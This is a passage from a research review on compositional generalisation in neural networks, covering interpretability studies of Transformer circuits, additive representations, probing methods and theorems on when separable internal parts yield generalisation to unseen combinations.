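Success on unseen combinations is weak evidence of composition unless their correct outputs differ from those of every training combination. Many unseen sequences can compute the same functions as sequences in the training data, so researchers need to run many inputs through both the test and training combinations and compare the outputs, including partial matches. This requires access to the training data, which outsiders do not have for most large language models. A high score from one of those models is therefore hard to interpret.

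A failure is weak evidence that a network can't compose unless the network had a fair chance to learn the parts. Each part should appear in training in varied positions and next to varied other parts, and the experimenter should test the parts separately, as Willkomm and colleagues did. The 0% on random letter codes looks less conclusive by this standard. Direct models trained on those codes at one length failed completely at other lengths, so they may never have learned the individual functions they needed to combine. Repeating the test in a second notation with the same meanings would also help, because a score that changes with the notation doesn't measure composition alone.

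A network that passed such a test would behave as if it composed its answers, at least over the range tested, and a list of memorised functions could not explain its success. The test would not show whether the network has separate parts that people could find and study. Willkomm and colleagues reserve their highest grade of evidence for recovering explicit rules from a network's internal states and showing that those rules predict its answers, which they did not attempt.

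## What has been found inside networks that generalise to new combinations

Passing a demanding test does not show whether a network reuses the same internal part wherever the same word or rule appears, or whether a person can follow how it does so. Researchers have mostly studied these questions in tiny Transformers trained from scratch on one invented task, because they then know exactly which combinations the network has seen.

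### One addition module for two kinds of input

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer Transformer to do sums in which some of the numbers have names. A typical input is "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19", and the answer is 36. The numbers run from 0 to 58 and then wrap around, so 40+30 gives 11. The network therefore has to look up the value of a name and add, which are quite different tasks.

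The training data left out about 30% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers, even when variables stood for the numbers, so if 1+3 was missing, "c+3" was missing too whenever c was 1. Certain variables also never appeared on one side of the plus sign. The trained network got 99.4% of the sums with missing pairs right, and 99.6% of the sums with a variable on the unfamiliar side.

In a further experiment with plain numbers, networks generalised to all the pairs after training on only about a quarter of them. Having seen the same sum in reverse, such as 3+1 for 1+3, can't explain much of this generalisation, because the reversed versions of most missing sums would also have been missing from training.

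In the first layer, an attention head copies the name in front of each assigned number onto that number, so the 17 now carries the label "b". Meanwhile, the final "=" token (a token is one symbol of the input) collects the two items to be added. If one of them is "b", the second layer copies the value of the number labelled "b" to the "=" token. If the items are plain numbers, the second layer copies those. An MLP, a block that processes each token separately, then adds the two values.

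Exoo and colleagues tested this account in several ways. The list of numbers entering the MLP was almost the same for "3+4" as for "b+4" when b was 3. It also closely matched the sum of two separate contributions, one for each number being added. When Exoo and colleagues cut the addition circuit out of the network and ran it alone on every pair of numbers, it was right 99.94% of the time. Its units follow a pattern known from earlier work on this kind of arithmetic. For numbers *n* and *m*, the input to a unit has the form

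cos(2πkn/59 + α) + cos(2πkm/59 + β)

where *k* is a frequency and α and β are fixed shifts. Each number becomes a set of waves, and the waves reinforce one another at the right answer. No one adds like that in their head, but someone who knows trigonometry can follow it.

Part of the result follows from the design. Exoo and colleagues left out the first layer's MLP, which the task didn't need, so the network had only one obvious place to do the addition. The evidence of reuse is that named and plain numbers arrive there in the same form, which the design did not force.

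In the first 5,000 training steps, the network learned to add plain numbers. The lookup mechanism formed between steps 5,300 and 5,400, and accuracy on sums with variables jumped. But the network still failed when the variable "b" stood on the side where it had never appeared in training. The "=" token was attending to "b" too weakly, and the network corrected this only between steps 14,500 and 16,000. A second run went through the same stages at different times, with "k" as the problem variable. So for about 9,000 steps, the network had an addition module and a lookup mechanism that people could interpret, but it also had the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn said minds never have.

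*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar gap in networks whose representations do break down into roles and fillers, much as in Smolensky's construction. Networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. To explain this, the paper suggests that a network may develop compositional representations only for the pairings of word and role it has seen.

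### A circuit that fills in a template

In the task that Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, studied, the meanings of the symbols change with every exercise, as in the invented languages of Lake and Baroni's meta-learning. For instance:

- question: B S A
- examples: A = red, B = blue, D = pink, A S D = pink red

"S" swaps its neighbours, so the answer is "red blue". The network had two encoder and two decoder layers, each with eight attention heads. After training on 10,000 exercises, it got 98% right on 2,000 new ones with combinations of meanings that were not in the training data.

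Tang and colleagues traced the answer backwards through the network and found a five-step procedure in which one or two attention heads carry out most of each step.

1. Each symbol in the examples picks up its position in the question. A gets 3 and B gets 1.
2. Each colour takes over the position of its symbol, so red gets 3 and blue gets 1.
3. Each colour in "A S D = pink red" picks up the position of its symbol within that example. Pink stands for D, which is third, and red stands for A, which is first.
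4. Before writing its first colour, the decoder reads the first colour of the example's answer, pink, and picks up the number 3.
5. The decoder looks for the colour that got 3 in the second step. That colour is red, so it writes "red". The same search with the number 1 gives "blue".

Disabling the heads for the first step, along with others that do similar work, removed the position information from the later heads. For the third step, two heads were enough to carry the information, and disabling either one disrupted it. Tang and colleagues also swapped the positions of A and B inside the network, and the main output head switched its attention from red to blue, as expected from the account. The network's whole answer did not change in the same way, because other heads do part of the same job. Someone who has learned the five steps can therefore predict the main head's behaviour more confidently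 than the network's output.

The procedure works for any symbols, any colours and any rearrangement that an example shows, but it only copies the example's pattern of positions and fills in new colours. Tang and colleagues' pseudocode applies one function to its arguments and has no step for applying a second function to the result. A mechanism like this might explain why the network that Willkomm and colleagues tested did so well with new words in familiar patterns and so badly with three rules in a row, though that was a different network and may work differently. Here, people can learn how limited the composing is by reading the circuit, but not from the score of 98%.

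### Specialised layers

Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, looked for structure at the level of whole layers. The training sequences came from an artificial grammar that starts with one symbol and repeatedly replaces each symbol with several others, so every sequence has a hidden tree structure. Liu gave each layer a specialisation score, which is high if the layer's attention depends on where tokens are in that tree.

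Networks that read from left to right specialised mostly in their first two layers, and networks that see the whole sequence at once specialised in their last. In both kinds, the average score rose from about 0.1 to between 0.5 and 0.6 over the first 5,000 steps, while the networks memorised. It then levelled off as they began to handle new sequences from the same distribution. They learned to handle new combinations of rules last, after about 15,000 steps.

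This is weak evidence about mechanism. Liu says that specialisation and generalisation are only correlated, and that interventions would be needed to show whether one causes the other. The correlation isn't simple either, because in the left-to-right networks the average score fell from about 0.6 to 0.5 while generalisation to new combinations improved. Liu takes this to mean that the work was concentrating in one layer. Liu also treats a score of 0.51 in both kinds of network as a sign that they perform equally well, but the score measures attention, not accuracy. Even if specialisation and generalisation are causally linked, knowing that a layer is sensitive to the tree doesn't show what the layer computes.

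### Two solutions in the same network

A network may also contain a compositional solution alongside another. Kumon and Yanaka (2025, *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*) trained small Transformers on 80,000 English sentences, either to translate them into Japanese or to turn them into logical formulas. In training, phrases like "on the table" described only direct objects. In one test such phrases described subjects, as in COGS, and in another they described indirect objects ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat").

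Kumon and Yanaka then searched each trained network for a subnetwork that generalised better than the whole. They did this by learning a mask, which switches some weights off and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Task | Network | Phrase on an indirect object | Phrase on a subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Whole network | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Translation | Best subnetwork found | 91.4% | 57.0% |
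| Logical formulas | Whole network | 55.3% | 0.1% |
| Logical formulas | Best subnetwork found | 91.2% | 12.4% |

Kumon and Yanaka trained the masks on part of the generalisation set, so the search for subnetworks used correct answers to structures that were absent from the networks' training data. They measured accuracy on the other part, and cite evidence that a mask of this kind learns little of a task by itself. The figures are good evidence that a network scoring 47% contained most of what it needed to score 91%, and that the rest of the network lowered its accuracy.

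To find out what the subnetwork relies on, Kumon and Yanaka erased grammatical information from every layer in turn, so that no linear probe could recover it. Erasing all information about where phrases begin and end reduced accuracy on indirect objects almost to zero, so the subnetwork uses grammatical structure. They then erased only the boundaries of phrases attached to indirect objects. Accuracy fell much less, although they had expected it to fall to zero again because a solution that composes the meaning from the grammar would need this information. They conclude that the subnetwork also relies on a non-compositional solution, even though it generalises far better than the whole network.

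The conclusion is plausible, but Kumon and Yanaka reach it by elimination. They count a solution as non-compositional if it works without the grammatical features they erased, and they do not identify what it does instead. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read. They reply that erasing all phrase boundaries was enough to ruin performance, so the network must store most of this information linearly. This supports the method for phrase boundaries in general, but less so for the narrow piece of information the argument depends on. The erasure seems to do little damage to other information. When they erased all phrase boundaries, the accuracy with which a probe could translate single words from the subnetwork's states dropped only from 87.9% to 83.8%.

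Two further results support their reading. In translation, accuracy after the erasure hardly changed beyond 200 passes through the training data, while the intact subnetwork kept improving until training ended at 500. This suggests that the network learned the grammatical solution gradually and the other one early. Kumon and Yanaka also added training sentences in which relative clauses described indirect objects. The whole network's accuracy improved by about 40%, but its accuracy after the erasure improved only slightly, so the gain must have come mostly from the grammatical solution. How compositional the mechanism is therefore seems to depend on the training data as well as the architecture.

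Surprisingly, erasing the information about phrases attached to *direct objects* considerably raised accuracy in the tests on subjects, especially for logical formulas. The subnetwork had apparently tied such phrases so closely to direct objects that it did better once it could no longer detect them there.

### Two routes to an answer in language models

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for composition in large language models, mainly a model from the Llama 3 family with three billion weights. They used two-step questions, such as the Spanish for the opposite of a word or the birth year of a film's director. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new item, with no instructions.

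Even when the model could do every step of an item separately, it failed on the combination in 20 to 100% of cases, depending on the task. On a sample of four tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. It was 18% for o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers. All these models are from 2024 and 2025, so the rates will not describe current models.

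Khandelwal and Pavlick asked whether the model had worked out the intermediate answer for the items it got right. They used the logit lens, which feeds a hidden representation from a middle layer straight into the model's final output step to produce a ranked list of likely words. If the model gets from "bogus" to "auténtico" by way of "authentic", for example, then "authentic" should appear near the top of that list. They scored each item by the reciprocal of the highest rank that an intermediate answer reached in any layer, so first place scores 1 and tenth place scores 1/10.

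The scores fell into two groups, with 82% of items either below 0.1 or at 0.5 and above. In the Spanish task, the opposite showed up before its translation in nearly every item, while in the film task the director showed up in almost no items. Doubling a number after adding 10 and doubling it after adding 100 also gave different patterns, so the difference isn't simply one between words and facts or between words and numbers.

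The model's route, judged by how visible the intermediate answer was, had only a weak relationship with accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22). It was more closely related to the geometry of the model's representations. For some tasks, adding the same vector to the representation of any input brings it close to the representation of the right answer. The better this worked for a task, the less visible the intermediate answer was (r² = 0.65).

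To check whether the model used these intermediate answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick used activation patching. They moved a state from a run that was finding the German for the opposite of one word into a run that was finding the Spanish for the opposite of another. The original answer's score dropped by 0.95 on average, and the score for the Spanish opposite of the word from the German run rose by 0.20. So the model sometimes translated the transplanted opposite into Spanish, as a compositional mechanism should. The effects were smaller for questions about products and companies, and smaller still for items with no visible intermediate answer.

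It is harder to establish that a model takes the direct route, because an intermediate answer may exist in a form that the logit lens can't decode, although a second decoding method gave broadly similar results. The study also provides little evidence about unseen combinations, because a model may have seen a film and its director's year of birth on the same page. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the compositional route to generalise better, but say that they did not test this. They did find that the same model handles two tasks of the same form differently, so it is doubtful that "is this model compositional?" has a single answer.

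### The same picture from different internals

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes the position of one pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole image. The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. Kumar and colleagues copied the layout of a network that draws a skull, gave the copy new random weights, and trained it in the ordinary way to produce the same colour at every pixel, so the two skulls look identical.

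Every unit inside such a network also has a value at every pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture. In the bred network, the left and right halves of these pictures match from the early layers onwards, and different units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's units form a patchwork, and the two halves match only in the final output. Changing a single weight of the bred network may make the skull open its mouth or wink, while similar changes to the trained network smear the whole image. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured*, because it computes the same thing separately in several places, and *entangled*, because things that should be independent affect one another. They call the opposite a *unified factored representation*.

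The pair is a real counterpart to the forty-row table and the fourteen-part program for SCAN commands. The two give the same output for every input, but the one produced by ordinary training is much harder for people to understand.

But the comparison does not test compositional generalisation. Training covered the whole picture, leaving no held-out inputs to test the network on. Changing a weight shows what a slightly different network would draw, not how the trained network handles a new input. Kumar and colleagues present the harm to generalisation as a hypothesis and support it with examples from language models. GPT-3, for instance, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. This would be expected if the model had separate mechanisms for adding different things. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but its correct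 answers don't show whether it had one mechanism for adding or several that all worked.

Later work gets closer to generalisation. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, built a network by hand for the absolute value of a number, using

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The tidier network is right for every input, while networks trained on examples from a limited range go wrong outside it. The tidier network therefore generalises better here, although this tests a wider range of inputs rather than new combinations. Lehman and Stanley also point out that examples between −1 and 1 fit a repeating triangular wave just as well. A network with a unified representation of that wave would generalise in a perfectly regular way but would wrongly give 1 for an input of 3.

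In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a Transformer alongside a second network that learns the regularities in the Transformer's hidden states, and rewarded the Transformer for states that the second network could compress. The task was division modulo 97, tested on problems that were not in the training set. In the median case, the Transformer reached 99% on the test in about a twelfth of the steps it needed without this reward. The ordinary Transformer also reached 99%, so the experiment links regular representations to how soon a network generalises, but does not show whether a network can generalise without them.

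### Which networks people manage to read

The clearest examples of a readable compositional mechanism come from Exoo and colleagues and from Tang and colleagues, both of whom worked under conditions that made success likely. Exoo and colleagues used a network with one attention head per layer, and left out biases and normalisation, two standard components, to make the circuit easier to find. They analysed one training run in detail, and already knew from earlier research what an addition circuit looks like. Tang and colleagues say that their analysis took substantial human effort and would be less feasible in large models.

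These choices are sensible for a first study, but they become a problem when people count the published cases and conclude that networks which generalise tend to be readable. A group that spends months on a network and can't make sense of it has little to publish. As an invented example, if one in five networks that generalise had a readable mechanism, and researchers published 90% of the readable cases but 10% of the others, then 18 of every 100 networks would appear in print as readable and 8 as unreadable. About 69% of the published cases would be readable. Nobody knows the real figures because nobody keeps a record of failed attempts.

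Selection can also work in the other direction. Kumar and colleagues wanted to show that a network can produce good outputs while being disorganised inside, and the skull is a striking example. They say they chose weight changes that showed both networks at their best, and they released the full set so others can check.

The studies by Kumon and Yanaka and by Khandelwal and Pavlick are less exposed to this effect. Each pair chose which information to look for, then removed it or searched for it, so they would have had a result to report even if no one could understand the whole mechanism. Both studies found a mixture of compositional and other solutions. Two studies are too few to show that mixtures are the norm, but they are better evidence of what is typical than a collection of successful circuit analyses.

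### What would settle the point

Finding one more readable or unreadable circuit would reveal little about how often networks that generalise to new combinations have readable circuits. To measure that, researchers would have to train many networks, with different designs and random starting weights, on a task whose held-out combinations rule out shortcuts such as composition equivalence. They would then select two groups of networks by their scores alone, before looking inside any of them. Both groups would do equally well on the training combinations, but only one would pass the test on held-out combinations. The people analysing the networks should not know which group a network came from, should have the same amount of time for each, and should report every attempt.

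If researchers found reusable parts in nearly all the networks that passed but in few of those that failed, and changing those parts altered the answers to held-out combinations as predicted, they would have strong evidence that compositional behaviour goes with compositional mechanisms, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect. If the parts were equally common in both groups, something else would have to explain the difference in scores, such as the weak connection to "b" that limited the network of Exoo and colleagues.

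Finding no reusable parts in a network that generalised to new combinations would be the most surprising result, and the hardest to trust. Analysts would need to show that their methods reliably find such parts when they are built into similar networks on purpose. If the methods passed this check but still found nothing in a network that handled every new combination, that network would be the counterexample Fodor and Pylyshyn's critics have been looking for.

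Whether people can understand the mechanisms must be measured separately. Researchers could run the prediction test of Barez and colleagues on new combinations for every network that passed, including those the analysts gave up on. The share of networks for which an explanation improved people's predictions would be the first real estimate of how often people can understand networks that generalise.

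## Do separable internal parts produce generalisation?

Most researchers who have looked for compositional mechanisms started with a network that handles new combinations and searched it for parts. Others give a network cleanly separated parts, or find such parts already inside it, and then test it on combinations absent from its training data. These networks often fail the test, so building a network with separate, readable parts is not enough to make it generalise.

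### A network that starts with separate parts

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, trained networks to draw a square picture of one blurry spot, or bump, given the x and y coordinates of its centre. Separate input units carried the two coordinates, so the input was disentangled by construction. No training picture had a bump centred in a square region in the middle of the image. The networks still saw every value of x and every value of y, because bumps elsewhere lay in the same columns and rows.

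The trained networks drew bumps well at positions seen in training. For points just inside the held-out region they sometimes drew a partial bump, and further in they drew several bumps at once. The picture for a held-out point was roughly a blend of the training pictures with a bump in the correct column and those with a bump in the correct row. The same failure occurred with four different encodings of the coordinates, and with a plainer network in place of the convolutional one.

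To see what happened to x and y on the way through, Liang and colleagues tracked two measures from layer to layer. One was how well a linear probe could recover the coordinates. The other was a factorisation score, which compares how a layer's activity changes when x moves slightly with how it changes when y does:

score = 1 − |g_xy| / (g_xx + g_yy)

Here g_xx and g_yy are the squared sizes of the two changes, and g_xy is the inner product of those changes, which is 0 when they are at right angles. A layer that fully separates the coordinates scores 1. The lowest possible score is 0.5, which occurs when moving x and moving y have exactly the same effect.

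Liang and colleagues conclude that later layers remix the coordinates, and their maps of each layer show heavy distortion in the held-out region. But both measures fell only gradually with depth, while the held-out pictures were plainly wrong. Someone who probed the earlier layers would have found two clean, readable parts, even though the network could not combine them.

### What made the bumps come out right

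Two changes together restored generalisation. Liang and colleagues first gave every value of x, and every value of y, its own picture-sized grid of numbers. With this change alone, the network had the lowest error on familiar bumps and the highest on held-out ones. They then penalised complicated grids, so that each had to consist of a few simple, even patterns. The grids turned into stripes, a vertical one for each x and a horizontal one for each y, and the network could draw bumps in the missing region, even when that region was a corner of the image.

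Liang and colleagues' other change was to add pictures of single stripes to the training data, each showing one coordinate without the other. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross for a new pair of coordinates, by adding the two stripes together. When the training set also included a few ordinary bumps, all from outside the missing region, the network drew proper bumps inside that region.

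A bump of this kind is the product of a vertical and a horizontal stripe, bright only where both are bright, whereas the cross is their sum, bright along both. Training on stripes taught the network the parts, but it needed a small number of bumps to learn the rule for combining them. For an image N pixels wide, the number of training images needed to place 90% of the bumps correctly grew roughly as N³ with bumps alone, but only in proportion to N when the training set included stripes.

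Liang and colleagues argue that separate parts help a network generalise when it represents them in the same space as its output, here pixels. Both remedies fit this claim, but Liang and colleagues tested it only on simple pictures, and in both remedies the researchers knew beforehand what the parts should look like.

### Decodable is weaker than additive

A probe shows that a property is decodable, which leaves open how the representations of different combinations relate to one another. *Beyond Decodability* (2025) reports that networks trained on images often have decodable features without linear structure, and that they then fail on new combinations. "Linear structure" here means that the representation of a combination is the sum of one vector for each part:

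representation(orange square) = vector(orange) + vector(square)

If this holds, changing blue to orange shifts the representation by the same amount whatever the shape. So with two colours and two shapes, the representations of any three combinations determine that of the fourth.

Suppose each item is represented by two numbers. A classifier learns shape and colour from blue circles, blue squares and orange circles, and is tested on an orange square. For each property, it uses a straight boundary halfway between the closest training examples of the two classes, where standard training tends to put it.

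| Layout | Blue circle | Blue square | Orange circle | Orange square | Classifier's answer for the orange square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, shifts at right angles | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (4, 4) | Orange square |
| Not additive | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (1, 1) | Blue circle |
| Additive, shifts not at right angles | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (−3, 1) | (1, 1) | Blue circle |

In every row, a probe trained on all four items could read off shape and colour perfectly. In the layout that isn't additive, the shape boundary learned from three items lies where the first number is 2, so the orange square, whose first number is 1, falls on the circle side. Adding one orange square to the training set would move the boundary to 0.5 and correct the error. A probe trained on every combination can therefore succeed where the network's own readout fails, because the probe's training data includes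 the combination missing from the readout's.

The last row is additive, since orange always shifts the representation by (−3, 1), but the classifier still gets the unseen combination wrong. A least-squares fit to the three training items would get it right, because the values of a linear function at three corners of a parallelogram fix its value at the fourth. So additive structure makes the unseen combination predictable, but an ordinary classifier may not use that structure.

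### What the theorems guarantee

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, prove that additive structure can greatly reduce the data needed. Their result assumes that two properties have n values each, that every representation is exactly the sum of two vectors, one for each property, and that these vectors are as independent of one another as possible (together they span 2n − 1 dimensions). Two training combinations for each value are then enough to learn a linear classifier that is right on all the rest. With ten colours and ten shapes, a classifier trained on 20 combinations would correctly classify the other 80.

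Two training combinations per value are not enough if they are badly arranged. With four colours and four shapes, training could pair the first two colours only with the first two shapes, and the last two colours only with the last two shapes. Every value would then occur twice, but the data would not determine where a combination of, say, the first colour and the last shape belongs. The training combinations have to link all the values, directly or through other values.

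Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) later proved, in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, that under certain conditions representations must be additive, with the shifts for different properties at right angles. The proof applies to properties with two values each and a linear readout trained in the standard way. The readout must be right on every combination, and give the same probabilities, whichever permitted training set it learned from. In one permitted family, each training set contains one combination and all those that differ from it in exactly one property. For two colours and two shapes, that means any three of the four combinations. The converse also holds, so representations like those in the top row are sufficient for the readout to meet these requirements.

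The result is less general than the paper's title suggests. Much of its strength comes from requiring identical probabilities after every retraining, which Uselis and colleagues call an idealisation. A network needs to succeed only from the training set it had, and that doesn't always require the right angles. For example, the classifier above would be correct if the orange circle were at (3, 1) and the orange square at (7, 1). The proof also concerns a fixed representation with a new readout on top, whereas a real network learns both together.

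### What trained networks do

Uselis and colleagues (2025) trained image networks from scratch while varying how many combinations of properties the training set contained. With fewer than about 10% of the combinations, even the individual properties were hard to decode. From about 25% upwards, they were fully decodable, but accuracy on unseen combinations was only 60 to 80%. Above about 75%, sums of separate vectors accounted for more than 80% of the variation in the representations, and accuracy on unseen combinations passed 90% on most of the datasets. Adding up to four times as many pictures of the same combinations made little difference.

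Between 25% and 75%, then, the networks had readable parts without reliable generalisation. More varied training improved both additive structure and accuracy, so it is unclear whether the structure caused the accuracy or the variety improved each separately.

Uselis and colleagues (2026) found that additive parts accounted for 40 to 60% of the relevant variation in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of networks pretrained on huge collections of images. Models with more additive structure did better on held-out combinations. However, the researchers held those combinations out only from the small classifiers they trained on top of the networks. The networks themselves may well have seen similar combinations during pretraining.

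A linear probe can recover information even from an untrained network. In a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026), a probe recovered two coordinates as accurately from a network of about a hundred units with random weights as from a trained network. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also predicted the representation from the known properties. In one DINO model, a probe recovered the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes with an R² of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Those positions accounted for only 18% of the variation in the representation, against 2% in a random network. So training had added real structure, but most of the representation encoded something else, which a probe for position doesn't measure.

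A representation can also contain parts that add together but that a linear probe can't read. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) considers a network whose representation holds more concepts than it has numbers. If 100 out of a million concepts are active at once, the best nonlinear methods can recover them from about 920 numbers, but a linear method needs about 20,000, far more than the 4,096 of a typical language model. When concepts are packed this way, a straight boundary between them can become curved in the representation, so a probe that is perfect on familiar combinations may fail on new ones.

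### Models that can only add

Even an ideal representation limits what a readout can do with new combinations. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) study models with a fixed representation, where training adjusts only a linear readout. They assume that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square.

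They prove that such a model can respond to a new input only by adding up values it has attached to components, and to groups of components, that occurred together in training. With two components the model computes

- on a training input: f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b)
- on a new combination: f₁(a) + f₂(b)

The third term lets the model learn any training set, however irregular. The model has no value for that term on a new combination, so its output is only the sum of the parts.

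A model of this kind therefore can't solve some simple tasks. Suppose A and C belong to one class and D and F to another, and the model must give a positive answer for two items of the same class and a negative one otherwise. If the pairs A–C, D–F, A–F and D–C are all new, then f₁(A) + f₂(C) and f₁(D) + f₂(F) must be positive, while f₁(A) + f₂(F) and f₁(D) + f₂(C) must be negative. But the first two expressions have the same sum as the last two, and that sum can't be both positive and negative. Such a model can't infer that A matches C from the facts that A matches B and B matches C.

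Applied to each pixel, the theorem implies that, for a new pair of coordinates, a model of this kind can only draw the sum of one picture determined by x and another determined by y. This sum can never be a single bump, and it is very nearly what the failing networks drew. The theorem doesn't strictly cover those networks, because their representations could change during training, but it suggests that disentangling the input further would not have helped.

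When a task really is a sum, the model can still get it wrong. Lippl and Stachenfeld gave each symbol a hidden value from −4 to 4 and trained models to output the total for two symbols. Because training spreads the work over all the available terms, some of it goes to the memorised pairs, and the answers for new pairs shrink by a factor

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where p is the number of symbols that training paired with every other symbol, and S measures how strongly the representation encodes each symbol by itself. It is 0.5 if the representation does not encode pairs at all, and then m is 1. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is two thirds, so the model answers 4 for 3 + 3. With p = 3 the answer improves to about 5.1.

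Correlations in the training data cause a different failure. In another task, a context signal determined which of two features mattered. In the hardest version, the context alone predicted two thirds of the training answers. Many models relied on it, memorised the exceptions, and got every held-out combination wrong. Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained ordinary deep networks on image versions of both tasks. The networks' sums shrank in much the same way, and on the hardest context task they did worse than chance. So the theory applies beyond the simplified models it was proved for, at least on tasks like these, although a network that learns a better representation can in principle avoid these failures.

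### Parts that a network finds and does not use

Networks can also infer which parts make up a task and still fail to use them to perform it. *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?* (Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues, 2024) gives an early demonstration in small Transformers. Each task was a mixture of some of six modules, and the Transformer saw example inputs and outputs from the task before predicting the output for one more input. It predicted poorly on mixtures that were absent from training. Yet a linear decoder trained only on familiar tasks could recover the mixture from the network's hidden states, even for the new tasks.

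Kobayashi and colleagues then forced the Transformer to pass what it had inferred about the task through a bottleneck to a second component, which used it to assemble a small network for the task. This version generalised, but it failed completely on tasks not made from the six modules, which the ordinary Transformer could partly do, so it had specialised in recombining those modules. The second component had the same form as the program that generated the tasks, which may be why this version generalised. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* reports that a broadly similar bottleneck brought little benefit across a range of tasks. The model extracted the right variables, but its later processing did not use them well.

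A year after the Transformer study, three of the same researchers found separable internal parts and generalisation in the same networks. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained plain feedforward networks on similar modular tasks and increased both the number of training tasks and the size of the network. With enough of both, the networks generalised, even though larger networks have more capacity to memorise. In one experiment, the networks reached an R² of at least 0.95 on held-out tasks with each of six ways of describing the task to them, and a linear decoder recovered the modules from a hidden layer with an R² of at least 0.90.

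The most impressive result came when the network received only examples of each task. A linear decoder scored −0.23 on that input, worse than guessing the average, but 0.90 on the hidden layer, so the network had inferred the modules and encoded them in a form that a linear decoder could read. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a feedforward network can approximate the whole family of tasks with a number of units that grows only linearly with the number of modules, while the number of possible tasks grows far faster.

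These figures can't show that decodable modules caused the generalisation, because all six networks succeeded and there is no failure to compare them with. The earlier Transformer did fail, and its modules were also decodable. In image generators, however, Redhardt and colleagues report that decodability correlates with success at combining familiar concepts. The most natural reading is that networks that generalise on these tasks usually have decodable parts, but that having decodable parts is a much less reliable sign that a network generalises.

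### Homomorphism error

A better measure might test how a network's representations combine, rather than whether each part is readable. An and Du (2026) propose one in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*. A homomorphism is a map that preserves how things combine, like the functors in Duneau's framework. If a network's mapping from phrases to internal states were a homomorphism, some fixed operation would turn the states for "jump" and "twice" into the state for "jump twice". An and Du train a small model to perform that operation, and call its average squared error the homomorphism error.

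An and Du trained small Transformers on commands like those in SCAN, inserting up to 15 meaningless words such as "foo" into the training data. As the number of these words rose, the error for "twice" and "thrice" went from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy on longer commands fell. A curve fitted to the averages predicted accuracy from the error with an R² of 0.73. They then added the error to the training objective, so that the networks learned to keep it low. This produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy across five random starts (p = 0.023).

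The correlation is less impressive than it looks. Average accuracy fell only from about 47% to 42% across the whole range of noise, while accuracy for the same kind of network varied between roughly 40% and 60% depending on the length of the test command. The curve also runs through the averages for each noise level, which hides differences between individual networks. The error and accuracy both change steadily as noise increases, so anything else that rises with noise, such as the number of meaningless words, would also predict accuracy. A stronger test would be whether the error predicts which of several networks trained with the *same* noise will do best.

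A more basic problem lies in the target. An and Du define the state for a combined phrase as the mean of the states for its two words:

h(jump twice) = ½ [h(jump) + h(twice)]

During training, the operation receives both of these states as input, so it can reach zero error by averaging them, whatever the network, even one with random weights. Any remaining error depends on how well the small model has learned to average and on the scale of the states, since halving every state would cut the squared error to a quarter. In the diagnostic formula, the operation receives only the state for "jump", so the error does depend on the network. But it then measures how well the state for "twice" can be predicted from the state for "jump", which is different from whether the network applies "twice" correctly.

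The training result is the more interesting of the two because it comes from an intervention. The extra objective seems to have helped, but to show that compositional structure was the reason, An and Du would need to compare it with a penalty that shrinks the hidden states equally while pairing words at random. They trained on commands with at most two actions and tested on commands with 5 to 12, so the gain concerns productivity more than systematicity.

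### Which structure helps, and with what data

The penalised grids for the bumps and the second component for the modular tasks are the best evidence that internal structure can cause generalisation. They are the only experiments here that improved generalisation by giving the network structure that clearly matched the task, without changing the training combinations. In both, the structure extended to the output and gave the network a place for each part and a suitable way to combine them. Separate inputs and decodable hidden states provide the parts but not a way to combine them, and networks with either can fail completely.

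An additive representation, in which each property adds a shift at right angles to the others, is enough for naming an object's properties, because the readout can handle each property separately. When the answer depends on how the parts interact, as with a bump or a judgement that two things match, the later layers must compute that interaction, and the training data must include examples from which they can learn it.

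A network's structure cannot make up for training combinations that fall into unconnected groups. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained their successful network on tasks in which some modules never appeared with the others, its performance on new combinations collapsed. The ordinary Transformer's performance hardly changed because it already generalised poorly. Redhardt and colleagues likewise find that increasing a network's size helps only if the training tasks cover and connect all the modules. The training set must also not make one part so predictive that the network can neglect the others.

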